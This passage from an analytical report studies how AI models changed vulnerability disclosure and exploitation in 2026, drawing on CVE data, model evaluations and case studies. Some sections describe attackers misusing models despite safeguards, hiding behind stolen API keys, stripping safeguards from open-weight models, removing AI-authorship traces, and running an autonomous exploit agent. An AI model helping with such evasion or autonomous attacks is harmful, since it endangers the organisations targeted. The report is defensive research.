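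The shift still distorts the comparison. Difference-in-differences assumes that a change affecting one group does not affect the other. A researcher who reports a flaw to Adobe instead of Apple lowers the Glasswing total by one and raises the comparison group's by one, which makes the effect of access look smaller. Applying Mosk's estimates to the 981 researchers suggests roughly 30 extra reports a month for other non-Chinese vendors. That is negligible next to thousands of CVEs a month, but a small vendor's count could jump because a few skilled researchers had turned to its products. An analyst looking only at that vendor might conclude that its code had become worse or that it had bought better tools.

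### What happened to exploitation

The share of Glasswing flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.92 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, or about two-thirds of the earlier rate of 1.4%. The share that attackers were already exploiting at publication fell by about 70%. On their own, these figures look like a large improvement for defenders.

Mosk argues that these declines in the share of flaws exploited mostly reflect dilution. Suppose attackers use 6 of the 400 flaws that a group of firms discloses each month, or 1.5%. If disclosures triple to 1,200 and attackers still use 6, the share falls by two-thirds, to 0.5%, but those 6 flaws are as dangerous as before. The Glasswing firms' disclosures roughly tripled in the version of the comparison that gives more weight to large firms, so dilution could explain the whole decline.

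The number of exploited flaws supports this reading. About 6.5 of the flaws that Glasswing firms disclosed each month were exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. Neither that number nor the number of zero-days changed detectably relative to the 26 non-Chinese firms.

Dilution affects zero-days most because vendors often learn of them when someone detects an attack, while flaws found by searching code are usually not yet being exploited. Adding a thousand flaws found through code searches therefore lowers the zero-day share almost automatically.

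If defenders were finding flaws before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days should fall as well as the share. The number hasn't fallen yet, but the test is weak. The Glasswing firms have about four zero-days a month, and the count after the launch covers only April and May. With eight expected over those two months, a fall to four could easily happen by chance. Before the launch, attackers had also presumably developed most of the exploits they used in April and May, so any benefit would take time to appear.

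The data are nearly as weak on whether attacks increased. Mosk says they rule out a doubling of attacks on Glasswing firms but not a moderate change in either direction. That is true for the total number of flaws exploited within two or three months, but not for N-days, the flaws most likely to show attackers using AI to turn disclosures into exploits. For N-days exploited within three months, the study's standard error gives a 95% interval from a 78% fall to a 191% rise, so their number could almost have tripled without the study detecting it.

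It is also unclear from the study whether attackers became faster, because only five Glasswing CVEs from the launch period had their first known exploitation in the 90 days after disclosure, too few to estimate time-to-exploit. Lbath and colleagues looked for a change across all software and found none. Among flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of publication, the median delay was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. They think defenders may have absorbed the extra flaws, or attackers may not yet be using AI at scale or in ways the catalogues capture. They don't think the records can distinguish between these explanations.

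Changes in detection could hide either a rise or a fall in exploitation. The Glasswing firms' own security teams find some of the attacks on their products. They may have missed attacks if they spent the spring sorting through thousands of new flaws, or caught more if they used AI to search their logs. Mosk found the same pattern using CISA's catalogue alone, which depends less on any one vendor. This is only partly reassuring, because vendors report to CISA too. The Chinese comparison is also fragile, because exploitation of Chinese products takes so long to appear in the catalogues that the comparison rests on eight exploited Chinese flaws, against 59 at Glasswing firms.

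Exploit code, which is easier to count, did keep pace with disclosures. The number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code within three months rose by about two-thirds relative to the non-Chinese firms. Attackers had more ready-made code, but there is no sign that they used it more. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most profitable flaws. This fits Murphy and Stone's argument that a shortage of skilled labour, rather than of flaws, has limited attacks. If so, the result may not last once AI replaces some of that labour.

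The comparison was not designed to detect an overall rise in exploitation caused by better AI. It compares firms with and without Mythos Preview, while attackers could use whatever tools they had against both groups. If better AI doubled exploitation everywhere, the method would subtract the increase as part of the common trend.

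## How analysts tell that an attacker used AI

Evidence that an attacker used AI comes from code that investigators recover, AI companies' account logs, servers that attackers leave exposed, and attackers' own notes and claims. Vulnerability databases have no field for the tools an attacker used. CVE records describe flaws in products, often before any attack has happened, and KEV entries add only that exploitation occurred. Few victims could tell whether AI was involved, because they see only what reached their systems, and an exploit looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

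The standard vocabulary for describing attacks has a similar gap. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and sorted the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. All 13,873 recorded actions fitted an existing category, but the catalogue has no identifier for an AI system that chooses its own next step or runs an attack unattended. An analyst could log every step of such an attack correctly without recording that an AI was directing it.

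### The zero-day of May 2026

The 11 May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that the group believes an attacker developed with AI. The exploit targeted a flaw in a popular open-source tool for administering systems through a web browser. Prominent cybercriminals were planning together to use it against many targets at once.

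The main evidence was the exploit script. It contained many teaching-style comments, detailed help menus and unusually tidy formatting, all typical of code written by language models. It also included a hallucinated severity score for the flaw. Google has "high confidence" that the attackers used an AI model to help find the flaw and turn it into an exploit, but doesn't believe the model was its own Gemini.

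The comments and the invented score are better evidence that AI wrote the script than that AI found the flaw. A person could have found the flaw by hand and then asked a chatbot for the code, with the same result. Google cites the type of flaw as evidence that AI discovered it. The flaw is a mistake in the program's logic, a type that language models spot more easily than older automated tools do. AI could plausibly have found it, but people find logic mistakes too.

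Google reported the flaw to the vendor, and a patch is available (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Google says only that its discovery "may have prevented" the planned attack, but some coverage presents this as certain. For example, the headline of The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* credits Google with stopping the attack before it started. According to SiliconANGLE, errors in the attackers' implementation probably also interfered with the attack.

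Google didn't name the product, a CVE or, as Verdict notes, the attackers. Outsiders can't match the flaw to a CVE, if it has one. If the attackers never used the exploit against a victim, the flaw doesn't belong in a KEV catalogue or a count of exploited zero-days. The year's best-known AI-developed zero-day may therefore be missing from all the exploitation data.

### What AI companies see in their logs

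An AI company can sometimes see an attacker preparing. Google saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known CVEs and check exploit code. Google believes that building an exploit collection as large as the group's would be impractical without AI.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran one of them. Anthropic calls the group GTG-10007 and believes it was based in Changsha. The group set up Claude to search for vulnerabilities around the clock, even when its members were away. The search found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and the group confirmed them in its own lab. A separate search of network appliances produced more than a dozen possible zero-days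 in one month. The group also tried to break into the same kinds of appliances at government organisations, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the group used the new flaws.

In another case, a lone French-speaking hacktivist targeted European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, and the exploit worked on at least four victims' websites.

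These logs are stronger evidence than the style of a script because they record the work as it happened. However, Anthropic gives no CVE identifiers for the flaws, so nobody outside the company can check whether or when they entered the public record. Some of the dozen or more appliance findings may also be false alarms, as many of the reports sent to curl were.

Anthropic writes that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. This is consistent with the new flaws, because attackers can exploit a new flaw with a familiar method. Most of the attacks relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices, phishing and other well-known methods, which add little or nothing to a KEV catalogue. Guru and colleagues likewise found that the most common use of Claude was to develop malware, which 560 of the 832 accounts did.

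Guru and colleagues also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. Between the first and second halves of the year to March 2026, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, so it may not provide the early warning that vulnerability data lack. They also included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail, and these may not be typical of all the accounts Anthropic banned.

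Logs can also point to the wrong person when an attacker uses stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service. The hacktivist used stolen keys for a month and mixed the attack traffic with that of the keys' real owners. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

A company's logs cover only its own models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and all the cyber cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. This is good news about access to those two models, but it doesn't cover attackers who run a downloadable model on their own machines.

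OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has eight case studies, on scams, online targeting and covert influence operations, none of which is listed as vulnerability research. OpenAI may have seen less of it, caught less of it or chosen other cases to publish. Anthropic says that it picked its most notable cases rather than typical ones. The number of vulnerability cases in such reports is therefore a poor measure of how common such cases are.

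### Exposed servers and attackers' notes

Attackers sometimes leave their servers open to anyone who finds them. Google found one that held instruction files for AI agents and a dashboard for sorting more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets. CyberInsider reports that Google had not, at that point, seen attackers run an operation autonomously from start to finish.

By November, Google believed it had seen attackers fully automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities for the first time. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes another exposed server, which hosted a system called exploit_agent. When a vendor released a patch, the system worked out what the patch fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it without human involvement.

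The evidence here is unusually direct because the server held both the attack system and data stolen from victims, and the operator had left notes. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, quotes a configuration file comment, originally in Russian, that labels the AI keys "for auto-exploitation". The comment shows what the operator intended, and the stolen data suggest an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name a group or a state.

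Attackers' claims to their victims are less reliable, because people demanding a ransom have a reason to exaggerate. Anthropic reports that one group of extortionists claimed it could control car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but doesn't confirm the claim. Anything extortionists say about their AI calls for the same caution.

Investigators can also recognise the tools. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source AI tool meant for security testing, since at least August. The attackers targeted organisations including banks, hospitals, energy companies and government bodies. According to Google, such tools currently "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code. Google expects them to become stealthier. If they do, the number of recognised cases could fall even if attackers use AI more.

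### Google's judgement about N-days

In September, Google's analysts attributed the growth in exploitation to rapid use of high-risk flaws rather than a flood of new zero-days. They were much less definite about the role of AI. Greig quotes a sentence, beginning "It is possible that", in which they suggest that attackers may find it easier to use AI to analyse patches, announcements and published exploit code than to look for new flaws.

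Google's example was the BeyondTrust flaw that Hacktron AI's agent found. Attackers exploited it quickly, which is consistent with their having used AI too, but the published account gives no direct evidence that they did. The exploit_agent server later provided a real example of attackers using AI in the way Google had suggested, but a single operation can't show that AI caused the growth between January and August.

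Google's own zero-day figures complicate the other half of the judgement. Otto reports 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 a month from January to July and an average of eight a month in 2025. The average for January to August was therefore about 12 a month. Google's totals for all exploited flaws averaged 10.6 a month in 2025 and 17.6 in 2026. If those totals include all of these zero-days, N-days rose from about three a month to five. N-days would then have grown faster in percentage terms, but zero-days would account for more than half of the total increase.

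This calculation depends on the two counts covering the same set of flaws, which the published accounts don't make clear. August is also only one month of data, and Google revises its figures. Still, "not a flood" is a safer description of the 2026 data than the claim that N-days produced most of the increase.

### Exploit code that doesn't work

AI also creates false signs of attackers' progress. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 CVEs with 2025 identifiers. It reported that its coverage of exploits for same-year CVEs had grown by 16.5%. Much of the growth was associated with AI-generated code, some of which didn't work or was misleading. VulnCheck's chief technology officer, Jacob Baines, said that "AI-generated slop" makes real risks harder to identify.

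The problem continued in 2026. After the PHP project patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. Counting exploits that week would have made attackers appear suddenly more capable.

Analysts can remove most of this surge by counting flaws that have exploit code instead of counting exploits, because hundreds of files for two PHP flaws then add only two to the total. This method still counts a flaw whose only exploit is fake. Such flaws could account for part of the increase in exploit code that Mosk found at Glasswing firms, unless the collections had tested every entry. Fakes can also distort time-to-exploit if a publisher counts the first demonstration on GitHub, as the Zero Day Clock once did.

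Signs of AI in working code can also mislead analysts. Researchers use AI to write demonstrations, and an attacker who copies one has a script full of a model's comments without having used AI themselves. Similarly, traffic from ARTEX may come from a security team that the target hired to test its defences.

### What investigators miss

An attacker can easily remove the clues that linked the May exploit to AI. Deleting the comments and the invented severity score takes a minute, and a model can do it on request. Anthropic's report describes a similar practice in propaganda, where people asked Claude to remove the marks of automated writing from articles. After such edits, analysts may be unable to tell from an exploit's style who or what wrote it.

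Investigators also learn mostly about operations that went wrong. The May exploit had errors, the operator of exploit_agent left a server open, and Anthropic's cases involved accounts that it caught. An attacker who tests exploits properly, secures the server and runs a model locally would avoid these mistakes. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that even its count of zero-day attacks may not include all exploitation, and an AI case must both be detected and leave evidence that the attacker used AI.

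Analysts who rely on published cases also get the evidence late. The hacktivist was active in the spring, but Anthropic's report on the case came out in September. AI companies and investigators may warn victims and governments privately much sooner.

### Are the known cases the tip of the iceberg?

TechRadar's *This is the tip of the iceberg* takes its headline from Google experts' comments on the May exploit. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Greenberg that the AI vulnerability race has "already begun" and that it is a misconception to think otherwise. By September, the group's researchers were prepared to assume that all attackers use AI in some way, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

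Some of the evidence that attackers make only limited use of AI comes from older reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described attackers who "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster, without gaining new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's tracker described productivity gains in target research, deception and malware. Google reported the AI-developed zero-day three months later, so these descriptions quickly went out of date.

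More recently, Recorded Future's *AI Hype vs. Reality*, written after the launch of Mythos Preview, argues that AI tools still work best for capable operators and that their precise effect on the speed of exploitation is hard to quantify. Anthropic's cases count somewhat against the first point. The lone hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, and Anthropic thinks campaigns like this would previously have needed a team. But the students in Changsha were not beginners. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive cyber operations.

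The known cases almost certainly understate how many attackers use AI, because attackers have many ways to hide it. But that doesn't mean many of them use it to find or exploit new flaws. Most documented use is for other work, such as writing malware and sorting stolen data, and "using AI in some capacity" would include minor tasks such as translating an email.

Exploitation data provide a partial check for unrecognized AI use, because a KEV catalogue can list an exploited flaw even if nobody knows AI was involved. If attackers had successfully used large numbers of AI-made exploits for new flaws in early 2026, some should have appeared in VulnCheck's 31-day count, which stayed flat through June. A large, unrecognized rise in AI-made exploits during those months is therefore less likely, unless the attacks were also unusually hard to detect. The flat count doesn't rule out a rise since then,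 and Google's August figure of 22 zero-days is a reason to look for one.

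## Whether the data move before or after AI capability

Disclosure counts rose after AI models began to do well in tests of finding and exploiting flaws, at about the time defenders started using the models, and some months before published data showed more attacks. The rise may therefore have come before attackers adopted the models. But this order comes from a single episode, in which Anthropic chose to give defenders the strongest model first.

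### What the tests showed, and when

The early milestones came from research systems, and there was no visible change in disclosures after them. In November 2024 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches code, found an exploitable flaw in the database software SQLite. In August 2025 the finalists' systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, found 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code. Mayoral-Vilches, who lists both events, adds that these systems found 18 real, previously unknown flaws, at about $152 per task.

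The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023. In many of its exercises, a model must break into a target to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by AISI, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time in April 2026. AISI also simulates a company network, called The Last Ones, in which a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts a month later.

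The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks all involve flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mosk cites scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, which was then Anthropic's best public model. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the top American models averaged 76.2 by July. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the earlier trend.

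### Which came first

The table lists these events alongside Epoch AI's monthly CVE totals, Mosk's figures for Glasswing firms, VulnCheck's count of early exploitation and Google's count of exploited zero-days.

| Month | Models and tests | Public vulnerability data |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | AI Cyber Challenge final | 3,498 CVEs |
| March 2026 | Glasswing partners already using Mythos Preview | 5,923 CVEs; Glasswing firms' disclosures nearly double |
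| April 2026 | Anthropic announces the model; AISI publishes its tests | 5,650 CVEs |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and the downloadable GLM-5.2 come out | 7,815 CVEs; Glasswing firms above four times their 2025 average; early exploitation still flat |
| August 2026 | The downloadable GLM-5.3 comes out | 12,252 CVEs; 22 exploited zero-days, twice the average for January to July |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro comes out | 17,004 CVEs |

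The disclosure data lagged capability, since the partners needed the model before they could find flaws with it. But disclosures rose in March, slightly before AISI published its evaluation in April.

Nobody could have recognised this as a warning at the time. The March total was only about 9% above December 2025's, and the April total was lower. The near-doubling at Glasswing firms was a much clearer signal, but outsiders didn't know which firms to group until Anthropic named them on 7 April. Totals did not clearly depart from the earlier pattern until May and June, when the test results were already public.

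Disclosures followed defenders' adoption more closely. The rise at Glasswing firms started while they were first using the model and continued as more organisations joined. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, whom Cornelißen quotes, thinks AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing". The match is inexact because the record months from June onwards probably include flaws that defenders found in the spring and needed time to fix.

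Disclosure counts gave no warning of the first attacks that used AI. Google described the first known AI-developed zero-day exploit on 11 May, when the latest complete month of data showed a fall. The counts may have given some warning of a broader rise in attacks. VulnCheck's 31-day count was flat through June, and Google's zero-day count doubled in August. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions to CISA's catalogue by 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025, although the additions include old flaws. If attacks started to rise in August, the change in disclosures preceded them by five months if dated from March, or by two if dated from June, when it was clear.

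That is weak evidence for a general rule. Model scores and disclosures both rose through most of 2026, and two rising series will correlate whether an analyst shifts one by two months or by six. To measure a lead properly, an analyst needs several rises and falls. Virus levels in sewage became a trusted warning because epidemics come in waves, but disclosures have had only one AI-driven surge so far.

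Attacks could also rise before disclosures do. Anthropic's restricted release gave defenders a head start. If a developer instead releases the next big advance to everyone at once, attackers can immediately use the vulnerabilities they find, while defenders must prepare a fix before they publish.

### How far behind downloadable models are

One way to estimate when attackers will have comparable tools is to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor use or ban accounts.

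In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI paired each open model with the closed model it matched and counted the months between their releases. In October, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) used an index of many benchmarks instead. AISI returned to the question in December with *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which describes results from three new simulated networks with stronger security.

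| Source and test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short exercises | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| AISI, short exercises | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 |
| Lee and Barry, benchmark index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 |
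| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, downloadable in November) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4–5 |

A lag of four to seven months from April 2026 suggests a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview should have appeared between August and November. Whether GLM-5.3 was that model depends on the test. In Anthropic's own exploit-building test, it came close to Mythos Preview in August, after only four months. But counting back from August by Lee and Barry's lag puts it level with the closed models of January or February, before the Mythos Preview announcement. Both results can hold, because a model can be nearly as good at one task and still trail across a wider set.

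A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32% on ExploitBench. The best closed models took full control of the target program in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. AISI warned that month that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the jump Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. By December, an open model had caught up with Mythos 5, at least on the new networks, though neither model completed the hardest of AISI's simulations.

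These dates limit how reassuring the flat exploitation count is. VulnCheck's count ends in June, when the best model attackers could download was GLM-5.2, which was roughly equal to the closed models of the previous winter. The count therefore doesn't show what happens once attackers can run something like Mythos Preview without restrictions.

### Why the lag doesn't give a date for attacks

Some attackers don't need to wait for an open model. The malicious accounts in Anthropic's September report used the company's public models despite their safeguards. These attackers only have to wait until a closed model is released to the public and they find a way around its restrictions. The lag estimates matter more for attackers who want to avoid monitoring.

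Safeguards on open-weight models offer less protection, because users can remove them and nobody can recall the copies. AISI found that the safeguards hardly interfered with its tests. A developer can instead try to make the model less capable of attacks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, said it had done this with K3.1 Pro. A lag that AISI measures on a weakened model overstates how far behind its developer is. Even with the curbs, K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5.

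Cost is unlikely to hold attackers back for long. AISI estimates that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for around $1,000 each. If the CVE record comes out only with the update, attackers who work this way could start before the CVE count rises.

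Skill is a bigger obstacle, because an exploit is only one part of an attack. The Firefox exploit works only if a victim visits a malicious website, so an attacker still has to set one up and attract people to it. In AISI's simulated company network, a model starts with access, and the designers made sure a route to full control exists. Neither is true of most real targets. An experienced group can supply the missing steps, so it may gain from a new model months before a beginner can.

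The delay between access and visible harm is therefore uncertain, and opinions about it have changed quickly. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his claim from a few weeks earlier that a downloadable Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine". His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little visible effect. A run of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed, which people called "Black October". Attackers used one of the flaws, PHP2Shell, to reach password hashes and login secrets at a European government body. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes signs that the attackers used AI agents. Lambert still largely defends his claim but is now nervous about it.

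A month was too short a test, because attackers need time to build a new model into their methods, and victims and investigators need time to notice the attacks. But the October data don't prove the opposite either, because most of that month's rise was in disclosures, and the PHP2Shell attackers could have used a closed model.

### FIRST's forecast of disclosures

If disclosures followed a predictable path, a departure from the forecast would be a warning. For 2025, FIRST, the association of incident response teams, predicted 41,000 to 50,000 CVEs, according to BetaNews' *Record-breaking number of vulnerabilities predicted for 2025* (2025). The tracking site CVE.ICU counted 48,150, which is within that range.

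In February, FIRST (2026) forecast a median of 59,427 CVEs for 2026, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) reports that FIRST also called 70,000 to 100,000 "entirely possible". In June, FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000. By Epoch AI's count, the actual total passed both the February median and the June forecast in September. DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) also reports that the total passed the June forecast that month. The total has since passed 100,000.

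FIRST's February median forecast of 59,427 CVEs for 2026 was closer to the actual count through April than some accounts suggest. At an even pace, it implied about 19,500 disclosures by the end of April. The actual number was 20,265, or 4% more. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) found that disclosures over the same period were 46% above forecast, but it used a forecast of 43,757 for the year, well below FIRST's median. It attributed almost all of the excess to two organisations that had greatly increased their output.

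FIRST's June revision to 66,000 CVEs for the year did worse. CNAs had published 27,089 by the end of May, so the forecast implied about 5,560 a month from June, fewer than in March, April or May. Gamblin's revised forecast of 65,632 used data to 30 April. FIRST may have relied on the same data and so missed May's record.

The 90% interval has held up so far, but only because it is so wide: its upper limit is almost four times its lower one. On 21 November, more than seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, the total was still inside the interval. At the pace of early November, the total would pass the upper limit around 20 December, so an analyst who waited for that signal would get it long after AISI's test results.

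FIRST's longer forecasts already look far too low. ITPro (2026) gives medians of 51,018 for 2027 and 53,289 for 2028, about half of what CNAs published in the first eleven months of 2026. Disclosures could fall that far if defenders run out of old flaws to find, but the monthly figures show no sign of this yet. No one can predict from past counts when a much better model will arrive. A failed forecast shows that something changed without identifying the cause.

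### Extrapolating time-to-exploit

Zero Day Clock goes further and fits a curve to the yearly median time-to-exploit, after setting negative values to zero:

*median = a × e^(−b × (year − 2018))*

Here *a* is the curve's value for 2018 and *b* controls how fast it falls. Mayoral-Vilches reports that the curve has an R² of 0.98 and reaches a median of one day in 2028. R² measures how closely a curve follows the data:

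*R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean)*

The curve predicts for 2028 a median that the data had already reached four years earlier. The recorded median was half a day for flaws from 2024 and zero for those from 2025. The value of 0.98 is therefore weaker support than it sounds, even though a value of 1 would mean that the curve passes through every point.

Fitting the formula to the Clock's medians for 2018 to 2026 shows how this can happen. In the best fit, *a* is about 794 days and *b* is about 0.625, which gives nearly the same R² and the same crossing year. The curve gives 19 days for 2024 instead of half a day, and 10 days for 2025 instead of zero. These misses barely affect R², because squaring gives most of the weight to the largest numbers, and the medians for 2018 and 2019 supply about 74% of the total variation. The high R² mainly shows that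 the curve fits the oldest data, which matter least for a forecast.

Even a perfect fit would not validate the forecast, because right-censoring makes the recent medians too low. Suppose attackers always spread their first uses of flaws evenly over the ten years after publication. The true median is then five years, whatever year the flaws were published. For flaws published eight years ago, an analyst today sees only the first eight years of attacks and calculates a median of four years. For flaws published seven years ago the median is three and a half years, and for last year's flaws it is six months. A straight line fits these points with an R² of 1 and predicts that attackers will immediately exploit flaws published today, even though their behaviour hasn't changed.

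The Clock's recent medians can still rise for the same reason. Of the 483 exploited flaws from 2025, attackers had used about 261 by publication day. If it turns out that about 40 more flaws from that year were first exploited after publication, the median will rise above zero.

Mayoral-Vilches calls the fit descriptive rather than causal and notes that the curve has to flatten because the measure can't fall below zero. Repeating the fit on ENISA's catalogue, which is nearly a copy of CISA's and is also right-censored, gives a one-day median around 2029. A real test of the forecast would fit the curve to the early years only, then compare its predictions with later years after enough time had passed for slow exploitation to appear.

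### Testing models or watching the data

Direct evaluations may well give better early warning than vulnerability and exploitation data. In April 2026, within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement, UK AISI could show what the model was able to do, while disclosure totals were still ambiguous. Evaluators know which model they tested and when, and their results don't depend on how vendors number bugs or whether victims notice attacks. They can also measure a model's full ability by turning off its safeguards, as UK AISI and CAISI did with the American models they compared with Kimi K3.

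But evaluations go out of date quickly. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts, so the exercise could no longer separate the strongest models clearly. Results also depend on how much computing power evaluators allow. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (units of text that a model processes). The simulated networks also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

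Real-world data can show where tests overstate or understate AI capability. Curl's maintainers rejected most of the model's "confirmed" vulnerabilities, which no benchmark score would have predicted. Attackers may also combine models with stolen passwords or inside knowledge in ways that no test includes. Exploitation data also show whether anyone is using a capability, which tests can't show. AISI itself plans to track how AI-enabled searches and security tests perform on real systems.

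Comparing test scores with exploitation data is most useful when the two disagree. High scores with little recorded exploitation are a reason to check whether defenders are keeping up, attackers lack access or skill, or attacks are going unnoticed. Attackers have been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro since November 2026. The next comparison will be possible at the end of January 2027, when the 31-day count of exploitation for flaws published in December will be complete, apart from late reports.
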